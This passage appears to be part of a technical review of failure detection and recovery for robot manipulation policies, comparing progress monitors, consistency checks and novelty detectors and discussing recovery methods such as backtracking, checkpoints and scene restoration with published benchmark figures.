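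Agia notes that no method can be guaranteed to detect failures without failure data or assumptions about what failures look like. With failure data, the same ranking argument works in reverse. If a team has 19 labeled failures and sets the threshold just below the smallest of their maxima, the chance of missing the next failure is at most 5%, as long as it is exchangeable with the first 19. That assumption is much stronger for failures than for successes, because successful runs of one task tend to resemble each other, while the next failure may be of a new kind. The resulting threshold may also be so low that most successful runs trigger it.

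A few dozen recorded failures are still useful for checking a monitor calibrated on successes. If it catches only 10 of 30, the estimator or the alarm rule needs work, and changing α alone will probably not be enough.

After deployment, the team can count false alarms if it lets some runs continue after an alarm to see whether they succeed. Detecting a change in the false alarm rate takes many runs. In 100 successful runs, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate raises ten or more false alarms only about 3% of the time, so ten would be a good reason to recalibrate. But if the rate has doubled to 10%, the team will still see fewer than ten about 45% of the time and miss the change.

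## Choosing and testing the recovery

An alarm is only useful if the robot can then do something about the problem. What it should do depends on what the failure has changed. If the gripper has closed beside a cup, another attempt may be enough. If the cup has rolled in front of a drawer that the robot has to open, the robot must move the cup first. The main options are:

| Recovery | When it fits | Main weakness |
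|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask a person | Rare, dangerous or unfamiliar failures | Takes up someone's time |
| Back off and retry | The objects are still where the policy can handle them | Fails again if something is in the way |
| Return to an earlier state | A long task with recognizable intermediate steps | Moves the arm but not the objects |
| Run a learned repair | The same kind of failure keeps happening | Needs examples of that failure, or practice on it |
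| Restore the scene | Something left over from an earlier step blocks the current one | Can undo work that the task needs |

Other systems change only the policy's inputs. FARE edits the policy's stored history, and *VLA-Corrector* (2026) changes its written instruction. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, new instructions raised the success rate from 70.9% to 80.2% when a learned model checked the robot's progress, and to 82.6% when the check used information from the simulator.

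### What policies can fix by themselves

The simplest response to a failure is to let the policy carry on. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using 2,178 situations in which robot policies had failed at simulated tasks. Six policies started from these situations, with the objects shifted by up to 2 cm, and each had 26 seconds to finish the original task. Half of the trials began with the gripper fully closed.

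The benchmark sorts failures by what the robot has to do to recover. The averages below give equal weight to each policy and each of the four groups of tasks, and the last column shows the best result of any policy on any group:

| What recovery requires | Average success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the action, as after a missed grasp | 33% | 57% |
| Adapting the action to an object that has moved a little | 22% | 42% |
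| Restoring the object first, for example after displacing a bowl | 14% | 35% |
| Clearing away something else that blocks the task | 3% | 12% |

From normal starting positions, two of these policies averaged 87% and 97% on the same groups of tasks. The ranking of the policies is less reliable than the overall pattern because two of them have identical figures in 7 of 16 results, which suggests an error in the published table.

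Liu, Zhang and colleagues had people record 3,184 recovery demonstrations, then trained two policies on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations. Average recovery success rose only from 17.8% to 21.2% for one policy and from 23.0% to 25.4% for the other. Success from normal starting positions changed by less than one percentage point, although the stronger policy had little room to improve. In one example, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot had to move the bowl aside, but even after training on recoveries, the policy kept reaching for the bottle and pushed the bowl into a worse position.

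Recovery success also fell as the number of actions the policies executed from each chunk rose from 4 to 32. A robot that has just failed therefore benefits from getting new images more often than usual. But more frequent images don't help a policy that has never learned to move the bowl, so for the harder failures an alarm has to trigger something other than the policy.

### Asking a person

The BCVA system for opening doors calls a remote operator at every alarm. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a person only when the robot cannot continue by itself, and uses each call to train the robot.

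A vision-language model compares recent images with the starting scene. If the policy has stalled but the scene is intact, the operator demonstrates the task. If the scene has changed, a separate recovery policy receives an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". The vision-language model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt, which does not require the objects to be exactly where they started. If the repair fails, or the robot has not learned a suitable one, the operator demonstrates the repair, and the recovery policy trains on that demonstration before the next round.

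On four real-robot tasks, training on the collected data raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. Also running the recovery skills during rollouts raised it to 87.5%, so most of the improvement came from a better task policy. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5% in the first round of data collection to zero in the fourth.

### Backing off and retrying

Bellman-Guided Retrials returns the arm to a neutral position before each new attempt. Backtrack, Landeg and Tambe's system, instead plays the arm's recent movements in reverse for 25 to 150 steps, depending on the policy and the situation. It does this when a small model predicts from the policy's internal activations that the rollout will fail. That model is trained on rollouts labeled as successes or failures, not on progress labels.

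Backtrack records the arm's actual movement rather than the policy's commands. If the policy commands the gripper down into a table, the arm stays still, and reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened. Backtrack also reverses the gripper's actions, so retreating past the moment of a grasp reopens the gripper. This addresses a common fault in which the policy closes its gripper on air and never reopens it.

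On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, Backtrack raised the success rates of three policies from 61.0% to 68.4%, from 85.3% to 92.4% and from 94.7% to 96.3%. The policies without recovery had the same time limit, so extra time does not explain the gains. On three sets of shorter tasks, where the policies already did well, six of the nine results improved slightly and three got slightly worse.

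Retreating can also do more harm than good. For the strongest policy, combining a more sensitive alarm with longer retreats reduced success on the long tasks by 1.9 percentage points compared with no recovery. Landeg and Tambe suggest that frequent long retreats used up too much of the available time.

Both systems leave the policy unchanged, so it may make the same mistake again. FAR, the method by Hao and colleagues, uses value estimates to identify the actions that led to a failure. It then updates the policy using those actions as examples to avoid and alternative actions as examples to follow.

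### Returning to a checkpoint

*Rewind-IL* (April 2026) describes a system that returns the arm to a known good position instead of backing up by a certain distance. Before deployment, a vision-language model marks moments in the demonstrations that would make good restarting points, such as just after a completed grasp. The policy's image encoder turns the image at each checkpoint into a list of numbers.

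During a rollout, the system repeatedly compares the current image with the stored checkpoints. Once the similarity to a checkpoint has peaked, the system treats that checkpoint as passed and records the arm's position at the peak. After an alarm, the arm moves directly to the position recorded for the most recent suitable checkpoint, and the policy restarts without its old plan. If someone reopens a drawer the robot had closed, the scene looks like an earlier stage, so the system can select an earlier checkpoint.

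The alarm measures how much each new action chunk disagrees with the plan from one step earlier, and does not use a progress score. Its threshold is the 99.9th percentile of individual readings from ten successful runs. On six real tasks with a two-armed robot, it caught 92% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2%. Like any consistency check, it can still miss a robot whose plans stay consistent while it hovers with an empty gripper.

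They tested recovery with 20 rollouts per task, both undisturbed and with a person interfering until a step visibly failed. They also replaced the detector and the recovery separately. The alternative detector was the one by Xu and colleagues. The alternative recovery backed the arm up only until the alarm signal cleared:

| Detector | Recovery | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success |
|---|---|---|---|
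| None | None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Plan disagreement | Return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Xu and colleagues' | Return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Plan disagreement | Back up until the signal clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Changing the detector lowered performance by 6 to 9 percentage points, while changing the recovery removed almost the whole benefit. Backing up until the signal cleared left the arm on the path that had led to the failure, so the policy failed again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues saved the state every 20 steps in a single rollout and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy could finish the task from the two states saved before the failure but from none of the later ones, which fits this explanation.

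The large gain with disturbances depends on the design of the test. The person interfered in every rollout until something failed and then stopped, so the policy alone had little chance of success, while a robot that recovered could continue without further interference. The 13-point gain without disturbances is a better guide to ordinary use. The direct return also requires free space between the arm and the checkpoint, and it doesn't put objects back. On towel folding, where the cloth rarely returns to its earlier shape, success with disturbances reached only 55%.

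### Learning how to recover

A learned repair can do things that the original policy never does, such as turning a fallen bottle upright. UniIntervene (June 2026), the system by Deng and colleagues whose risk score tracks the recent trend in value, also chooses a target for the repair. For each task, it stores 120 to 240 pairs of states, each made up of a lower-value state and a higher-value one that the robot reached shortly afterwards. After an alarm, it finds the pair whose earlier state looks most like the present one, and a learned policy moves the robot towards that pair's higher-value state.

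The pairs come from short stretches of past rollouts in which the value rose quickly. Many of these stretches may show ordinary progress rather than recovery from a mistake. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on failures the memory does not cover.

UniIntervene reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% while robots learned five real tasks by trial and error, with a person ready to take over. Final success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test episodes per method, the difference could be due to chance. In a smaller comparison on two tasks, removing the retrieved target did not change the alarm's accuracy, but success fell from 95% to 85%. That is a difference of four episodes out of 40, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of target matters.

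People can also demonstrate recoveries. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations and 20 robot recoveries recovered in 28 of 80 trials. Adding 600 human recovery demonstrations with the paper's method raised this to 60 of 80. Mixing the same human data into the training set without that method gave 50 of 80, so how the data was used mattered as well as the amount.

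*RESETTLE* (2026) describes a smaller intervention. The system retrieves a similar moment from a successful demonstration and calculates a movement towards the robot's position at that point in the demonstration. A learned correction adjusts the movement to the objects and contacts in the current scene. The robot makes one such movement, and then the policy resumes with a new image.

### Comparing repairs before acting

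All these systems first detect a problem and then start a recovery. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) combines the two steps by predicting what would happen under each of three options: continue with the policy's plan, move the camera and get a new plan from the policy, or make a planned attempt to grasp the object at its current position.

A world model predicts how each option would change the scene, in the form of an encoded camera image 64 steps ahead. A progress estimator scores these predictions, and the robot takes the highest-scoring option. The system compares only options that start from the same moment, so it needs no alarm threshold, and scores from different tasks need not be on the same scale.

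Wen and colleagues tested five simulated tasks. In some episodes, a thin pillar hid the object from the camera. In others, the object slipped by 4 cm. Each condition had 30 episodes per method:

| Method | No disturbance | Object slips | Object hidden | Both disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Fixed schedule of camera moves | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
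| Fixed schedule of new grasps | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Options chosen by trying them all | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Neither fixed repair worked well for both disturbances, which supports choosing between repairs. Across the 60 disturbed episodes, ForkCast succeeded 18 times, the fixed schedule of grasps 13 times, and the policy alone 8 times. ForkCast's lead over the fixed schedule could be due to chance.

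The method in the last row ran every option in the simulator and picked the one that made the most actual progress. It succeeded in only one more disturbed episode than ForkCast. Better predictions of progress would therefore have helped little, and the robot mainly needed better repairs to choose from.

In most of the tasks, the progress score measures how close the object is to its goal, so it does not change while the robot is still trying to grasp the object. In 14 of 30 recorded decisions, all the options led to equal progress, mostly because the object had not moved yet. In the other 16, ForkCast picked a best option 12 times, compared with 6 for random choice.

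Wen and colleagues also report higher success in all four settings of a real-robot test, after training on 360 additional recordings from that robot. Speed is a limitation, because each decision took 1.4 seconds of computation, plus the time to find the object and move the camera. The robot has to look from several viewpoints before every decision, even if it then continues as planned, and raising the camera on the real robot took about five seconds.

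### Why skills fail in sequence

In tests by Wagh and colleagues (October 2026), kitchen skills often stalled because an earlier skill had changed the scene. In one sequence, the robot had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and then put a bowl on the cabinet, but it had learned the last skill with the drawer closed.

The study focused on the ten sequences that the policies handled worst. The skills in these sequences succeeded 79% of the time when run individually. When the robot ran them in sequence, it completed the first skill in 88.5% of rollouts, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%.

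To find the cause, they used the simulator to put different parts of the scene back in place whenever the monitor raised an alarm:

| What the simulator reset | All three skills completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects that the current skill does not handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Resetting the arm made little difference. The object the skill had to handle was usually within about a centimeter of its normal place. The problems came from drawers and other objects. If their effects added up, resetting both would give a success rate of about 35%, but the actual rate was much higher, probably because a skill often faces both problems and fixing one still leaves the other. Three independent skills with a success rate of 79% each would all succeed about 49% of the time, so a perfect reset removes roughly all of the loss in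 success from running the skills in sequence.

This also explains why retrying was often useless. At least one of eight attempts at a skill succeeded from normal starting scenes, but all eight failed from the blocked scenes tested. A diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations also failed from the blocked scenes.

### Detecting the stall and closing the drawer

The monitor runs a frozen image encoder, DINOv3, and adds a small trained network, or head, of about a million parameters. The head learns to predict normalized time, to score later frames higher than earlier ones, and to give frames from the end of failed attempts lower scores than frames from successful ones. The alarm uses the slope rule described earlier and goes off when the last eight scores are too flat three times in a row.

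Wagh and colleagues first set the threshold using conformal prediction on successful demonstrations. Scenes with leftover drawers and objects differ from those demonstrations, so the researchers chose the final threshold using recorded rollouts, which gave 95% recall and a 7% false alarm rate.

They also needed a skill for tidying up after an earlier skill, which no demonstration contained. They saved the simulator's state at every alarm, collecting about 14,000 actual failure situations, and then trained a policy on these with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on how close the drawer was to its original position, with a penalty for disturbing other objects. In the three kitchen scenes, the trained policy restored the drawer in 100%, 93% and 78% of attempts.

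This policy received exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot does not have. Wagh and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to copy it using only camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings. Each restoration runs for up to 150 steps, and the system responds to at most two alarms per skill.

The recovery rarely returns the drawer to exactly the right place. The last part of the system is therefore further training of the kitchen skills on 581 demonstrations that start from the kinds of scenes the recovery leaves.

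### What the full system gained

Each success rate below is an average over the ten sequences, with about 100 rollouts per sequence:

| System | First two skills | All three skills |
|---|---|---|
| Policies alone | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| Additional skill training only | 40.4% | 11.4% |
| Return home and retry | 43.2% | 12.9% |
| Monitor and restoration | 45.9% | 17.5% |
| Full system | 49.6% | 26.5% |
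| Perfect reset by the simulator | 67.3% | 51.8% |

The full system's success rate was more than three times that of the policies alone and twice that of retries allowed the same number of extra steps. But it closed only 43% of the gap between the policies alone and a perfect reset.

The full system used the additionally trained skills but the retry baseline did not, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain came from restoring the scene. Without the additional training, restoration beat retries by only 4.6 percentage points. Testing retries with the improved skills would have separated the effect of restoration from the effect of training.

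The statistical evidence is also modest. The full system's advantage over the policies alone had a p-value of 0.047 across the ten sequences, without correction for testing several systems. Neither restoration nor additional training was significantly better than the policies alone.

### When restoring the scene hurts

An open drawer can be a leftover or a necessary preparation. If the next skill puts a bowl on top of the cabinet, closing the drawer clears the way. If the next skill puts the bowl into the drawer, closing it undoes what the task needs. The effect therefore varied greatly between sequences. These figures use the skills without additional training:

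| Situation | Sequences | Policies alone | Retry | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer blocks a skill that does not use it | 3 | 0–1% | 0–12% | 9–29% |
| Retrying works about as well | 2 | 5–20% | 30–31% | 25–35% |
| Restoring does harm | 2 | 25–32% | 20–30% | 10–21% |
| A loose object is in the way | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both sequences where restoring did harm, the interrupted skill operated the drawer itself, so the restoration undid its work. Restoration did not harm every sequence with a drawer skill, since another reached 35% with restoration and 30% with retries. Still, a designer could avoid much of the harm by turning restoration off for skills that use the drawer.

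The last row shows the other limit. The restoration skill could move only drawers, although according to the diagnosis, loose objects mattered at least as much. Wagh and colleagues trained another skill to put objects back. It succeeded in 65% of isolated attempts, but with this skill, the robot completed only about 10% of full sequences.

### Why better alarms did not help

Wagh and colleagues blame the quality of the restoration, not the timing of the alarms, because success fell by about four percentage points when they replaced the monitor with the exact handover times. However, the handover times don't indicate whether the next skill will fail. A system that acts at every handover can interrupt skills that would have succeeded, whereas the monitor waits for a stall. The test therefore shows that restoring the scene at every handover was no better than waiting for an alarm, but not what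 a perfect failure detector would achieve.

A comparison of two versions of the monitor supports their conclusion more directly. An earlier version, with a different image encoder, had an AUROC of 0.782. The final version reached 0.903 and ran six times as fast, but the complete system succeeded about equally often with either one. The perfect reset also supports the conclusion, because it reached 51.8% while still relying on alarms to decide when to act.

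The figure of 0.903 may be optimistic. Larger and smaller versions of the same encoder reached only 0.741 and 0.739, so the result depends heavily on which version is used. Wagh and colleagues tested the head on sequences outside its training data, but all ten sequences rearrange the same 13 skills, so the head had probably seen most of the skills during training.

The comparison with general-purpose models needs similar care:

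| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final monitor | 0.903 |
| Earlier monitor | 0.782 |
| Robometer | 0.746 |
| GVL, using an open vision-language model | 0.718 |

According to a footnote to the published results, the matched comparison with Robometer and GVL used the earlier monitor. In that comparison, the task-specific monitor led Robometer by 0.036, not the 0.157 implied by the final figure. Even this narrower lead is useful, because the monitor is thousands of times smaller than Robometer.

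### The test on a real arm

Wagh and colleagues then tried the approach on a real Franka arm that moved cups, bowls and other objects. They ran three sequences of three skills, with 15 trials each. The policy was now π0.5, a large VLA model, which also carried out the recovery from a written prompt, replacing the learned restoration skill used in simulation. The alarm used the deadline rule instead of the slope rule. It caught half of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 26%.

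The monitor's first, nearly perfect result came from a test on the same objects that the head had trained on. When the researchers held out whole episodes, the AUROC was 0.625 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). When they held out whole sequences, so that the objects were new, it was 0.672 (0.51 to 0.83). The second interval narrowly excludes 0.5, but they treat neither result as distinguishable from chance.

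To test the recovery separately from the monitor, Wagh and colleagues compared attempts to place an object after the alarm had triggered. Three of 21 attempts succeeded with recovery, and none of 19 succeeded without it. If recovery had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the recovery group about 13% of the time. The overall success rates of the skills did not differ clearly, and they present the result as a proof of concept, not as an improvement in success.

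They blame the weak detection on the outside camera, which often cannot show a failed grasp. This is plausible because an open drawer, the typical problem in simulation, is much easier to see than a gap between a gripper and a cup. But so many other things changed that the test cannot isolate the camera's effect. Repeating the test with a wrist camera and measuring the gripper's width would show how much of the drop came from missing information. The existing data can't be used for this because the trials did not record the gripper's width.

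## How progress monitors compare with other failure detectors

Two of the studies described earlier compare a learned progress score with another kind of signal. In Liang and colleagues' test, Robometer's score caught 77% of failures, while a policy's uncertainty about its next action caught none. In Wagh and colleagues' simulation, detecting failures from errors in predicting the next camera image worked worse than guessing. Both alternatives were weak, so these results don't show how a progress monitor would compare with the best ones. The studies behind three stronger detectors, FAIL-Detect, Foresight and MIND, don't use a learned progress or value estimator as a baseline. Sentinel comes closest to such a comparison, because it combines a check on the policy's plans with a vision-language model that assesses progress.

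### Sentinel: contradictory plans and missing progress

The first half of Sentinel, the failure detector in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), is STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. STAC compares each new action chunk with the previous one where the two overlap. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes 8, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Two plans can differ even when nothing is wrong, since a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may choose left once and right the next time. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step and measures how far their distribution has shifted. It adds up these shifts over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful rollouts.

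Adding up the shifts helps STAC detect slight jitter that persists. But a long rollout also has a larger total than a short one with equally consistent plans, so some alarms may reflect only the rollout's length.

The second half needs no training. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. It took 14 seconds on average to respond. Given a single image instead of the video, it classified every rollout as a failure.

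Agia tested both halves on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, with failures that were mostly erratic, and on a real robot that pushes a chair:

| Task | Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | STAC | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Closing a box | GPT-4o | 77% | 91% | 87% |
| Closing a box | Both | 100% | 87% | 91% |
| Pushing a chair | STAC | 80% | 90% | 85% |
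| Pushing a chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Pushing a chair | Both | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Neither task provides strong evidence for combining STAC with GPT-4o. On the box task, STAC alone was more accurate than the pair. On the chair task, which had only ten failures and ten successes, the pair caught one more failure than GPT-4o alone but also raised one more false alarm.

The combination helped when the robot failed with consistent plans, for example by stalling or drifting away. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of failures, while the combination caught 93% and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Overall, Agia and colleagues report that the combination detected 18% more failures than either detector alone.

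Sentinel's progress monitor may not work as well elsewhere. Huang and colleagues tested a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in a similar role on four surgical tasks. Using video from the wrist camera, it caught 18% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successes, so it hardly distinguished the two. A trained progress estimator could replace the vision-language model and would respond much faster, but Sentinel's results don't show how accurate it would be in combination with Sentinel's other detector.

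### FAIL-Detect: unfamiliar observations and actions

FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, measures how far a rollout departs from successful demonstrations. Its best score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from those demonstrations into standard normal noise. Unfamiliar observations usually end up farther from the center of the noise distribution than familiar ones, so the squared distance from the center serves as the alarm score. A second score, random network distillation, also covers the policy's actions. A network learns from successful data to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and the copy is poor when the input is unfamiliar.

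Xu and colleagues compared nine scores that need no failure data, including STAC without its accompanying vision-language model. They tested each score on four simulated tasks, both under normal conditions and with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through. They measured accuracy in two ways, which gave 16 comparisons. logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of them, random network distillation in 10 and STAC in 9. logpZO came first in 9 or 10, depending on which of the published counts is right, and STAC in 4.

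STAC's main weakness was speed. It usually raised its alarm after the average successful rollout would have finished, and its score took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. The researchers left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow.

The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. A team that has to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

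A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so detectors that react to unfamiliarity can raise false alarms. In Agia's box task, three detectors based on image similarity flagged every successful rollout in which the box had an unfamiliar size or shape. STAC raised no alarm on 93% of the same rollouts. In their real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel beforehand or replaced it with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of their scores flagged too many successful rollouts, in some cases nearly all. They point out that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

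Learned novelty scores can also rely on a shortcut seen in progress estimators. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the images.

### SAFE and MIND: features inside the policy

A VLA model's internal activations may contain evidence of trouble before the robot's movements show it. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small model on activations from successful and failed rollouts to predict the likelihood that the task will fail. The paper tests this model on tasks outside its training data and finds that signs of success and failure in the activations carry over between tasks. It also reports a better trade-off between accuracy and detection time than its baselines.

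MIND, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, breaks the activations down further with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few of several thousand learned features. MIND keeps a feature only if a nameable fact, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. It then tracks how long each of these features has recently been on and how often it switches, and a simple linear model computes a failure score from this record.

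MIND overlaps with progress monitoring. If the policy decides to close the gripper but the "bowl grasped" feature never comes on, that is evidence that the task has not advanced. Without the record of how long features had been on and how often they switched, MIND's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of simulated tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another.

On four simulated tasks with the π0.5 policy, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991. It caught 99% of 77 failures, raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successes, and reacted a median of 10 steps after the failure began. A monitor that used the full activations instead of named features separated failures from successes about as well (AUROC 0.988) but took 25 steps to react.

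MIND did much worse on a real arm than in simulation. Its main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on a task where the arm placed a pot and its lid on a stove, and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task. Neither result differed clearly from chance. An averaged version caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, with one false alarm in eight successes. The small number of attempts does not seem to explain the drop, because MIND still reached 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation when its developers trained it on equally few rollouts. They attribute the drop to the recordings, in which an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

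MIND's named features could in principle help choose a recovery. However, when a language model used them to diagnose 48 failures with another policy, OpenVLA, it identified the right type of failure in only 15.

### Foresight: predicted futures

In *Foresight*, Zhang and colleagues use a world model that takes recent images and the policy's next action chunk and predicts an encoding of what should happen. A second network converts the sequence of predictions into a failure score. It trains on rollouts labeled only as successes or failures, and every moment of a failed rollout counts as a failure.

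They reran several rivals on three sets of long simulated tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Trained on failures | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, adapted | No | 0.90, 82% | 0.71, 50% | 0.54, 52% |
| SAFE without memory | Yes | 0.52, 50% | 0.61, 53% | 0.50, 50% |
| SAFE with memory | Yes | 0.91, 88% | 0.82, 74% | 0.72, 64% |
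| Foresight without memory | Yes | 0.88, 80% | 0.70, 71% | 0.73, 56% |
| Foresight | Yes | 0.89, 94% | 0.84, 80% | 0.76, 78% |

Without a memory of earlier steps, SAFE did little better than guessing. Foresight lost less without one. Its AUROC fell by 0.01 on LIBERO-Long, 0.03 on BEHAVIOR and 0.14 on ManiSkill-Long. Foresight's lead is clearest on the BEHAVIOR tasks, where successful rollouts averaged more than 8,500 steps. FAIL-Detect was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it could not learn from failures and because Zhang and colleagues replaced its image input with features from inside the policy.

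On a small real arm, Foresight reached an AUROC of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.79 with three policies, and 0.89 with a fourth policy on a larger arm. Memory was essential here, as the version without it reached only 0.50 to 0.59. A version trained on the policy π0.5 reached 0.94 on another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes skips a missed toy, picks up the next one and then goes back, and a detector not trained on such recoveries classifies them as failures. A progress monitor built around a fixed order of steps would have the same problem.

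The world model takes about 0.18 seconds per action chunk on a data-center GPU. Zhang and colleagues do not measure the delay between a mistake and the alarm.

Huang and colleagues' detector scores how well the actual image fits the range of outcomes its model predicts from the robot's commands. Using the wrist camera, it raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. Including the commands helped most when the image stopped changing. When the camera froze, the detector caught nine of ten failures, compared with two of ten for a version that did not receive the commands. A still image is easy to predict unless the model's input indicates that the arm should be moving. The commands should also help detect a jammed arm, but not one that hovers because its policy commands it to.

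### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Ranking these detectors from MIND's 0.991 at the top to FAIL-Detect's 76% near the bottom would be misleading even if all the studies used the same measure, because their failures differ. Xu and colleagues moved the camera, Agia and colleagues changed the size and position of objects, and MIND's developers shifted and rotated objects until 30% of attempts failed. Huang and colleagues staged 230 of their 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper. Using the wrist camera, their detector caught 99% of the staged failures and 88% of those the policy produced by itself. Using the fixed camera, it caught 57% and 20%. A test with mostly staged failures can therefore make a detector look much better than it would be in ordinary use.

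A monitor's accuracy also depends on how often the policy fails. In Agia's box task, the policy succeeded in 67% of rollouts, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 67% accurate. If the policy failed once in 20 attempts, the same monitor would be 95% accurate. AUROC and balanced accuracy avoid this problem, but precision does not. Zhang and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures on the BEHAVIOR tasks, whereas a reliable robot would fail much less often.

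When failed rollouts run until a time limit, their duration alone can identify them. If successful rollouts finish within 20 seconds and failed ones always run for 40, duration gives an AUROC of 1.0, although an alarm based on it may come long after the mistake. MIND's developers tested such a rule by raising an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of the successful ones. It reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. On two other tasks, they scored only the first few frames so that duration couldn't reveal the outcome, and MIND's AUROC was 0.58 and 0.72. The 0.58 is partly because most failures on that task happened after the scored frames.

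Foresight's results also depend partly on timing. In one transfer test, its AUROC was 0.64 but its balanced accuracy was 90%. With a constant threshold, that AUROC allows a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + 0.64)/2, or 82%, so the rest must come from changes in the threshold during the rollout. On the small real arm, by contrast, attempts with a given policy all lasted about the same time, so duration could not have helped much.

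Some studies also choose settings after seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues selected the alarm threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy, and the FAIL-Detect averages use the best score for each setting. Huang and colleagues instead fixed their thresholds using only successful rollouts. These differences might change which detector ranks first.

Finally, the studies define detection differently. Agia counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout. By that measure, one of the image-similarity detectors in the box task caught every failure under changed conditions, after 1.6 seconds on average. But it also flagged every success, so it was detecting the unfamiliar box rather than the failure. Huang and colleagues count only alarms after the failure begins. The MIND paper reports early alarms separately. On two sets of tasks, 29% to 38% of the alarms from the monitor that used full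 activations came before anything had gone wrong.

Even a delay measured from the start of the failure depends on how researchers define that start. For MIND, a failure begins at the last drop of the object or at the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever is earlier. Suppose 90% of successful rollouts have grasped the cup by step 70, and a robot misses the cup at step 40 and never grasps it. The failure then begins at step 70, so an alarm at step 80 has a delay of 10 steps, although it came 40 steps after the miss. Huang and colleagues did not use this rule. For half of their failures, they averaged the starting times that three annotators had marked, so their delays are not comparable with MIND's.

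### Which signals to combine

Comparisons within one study are more useful, especially when they separate types of failure. These figures from Huang and colleagues show how many failures each signal caught. All but the variation in actions use the wrist camera:

| Failure | Fit with predicted outcome | Image novelty (logpZO) | Variation in planned actions | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
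| Insecure grip on a needle | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needle slips | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Grip on tissue lost | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Blood covers the view | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Shunt (a small tube) disturbed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Monitoring the policy's actions caught every insecure grip but none of the slips. Monitoring image novelty worked well when the image changed a lot but poorly when a familiar object moved slightly in the gripper. A progress score based on the same images could easily miss a small slip too, at least until the object falls.

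The evidence therefore best supports pairing a progress monitor with a consistency check such as STAC. The consistency check reacts to jitter and contradictory plans before they delay the task, while the progress score catches a robot that hovers steadily with an empty gripper. Where STAC is too slow, a measure of disagreement between plans that needs less computation, like the one in *Rewind-IL*, could replace it. Stopping the robot whenever either detector raises an alarm increases false alarms, so this pairing makes most sense for policies that fail in both ways. If nearly all failures are erratic, Agia's box results suggest using the consistency check alone.

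A progress score may stay high after a mistake unlike anything in the estimator's training data. Novelty detection can help by identifying inputs that differ from that data. But novelty scores also flag successful rollouts in new surroundings, so it is probably better to use them to request a second check than to stop the robot. That check could use another camera or a larger model.

A prediction-based detector suits tasks where small slips matter, and a progress score adds the longer view it lacks. Huang and colleagues' detector covers only eight observations at a time, less than a second on their real robot. If each short movement looks normal, the detector can miss a robot repeating the same useless motion for half a minute or placing the object in the wrong spot.

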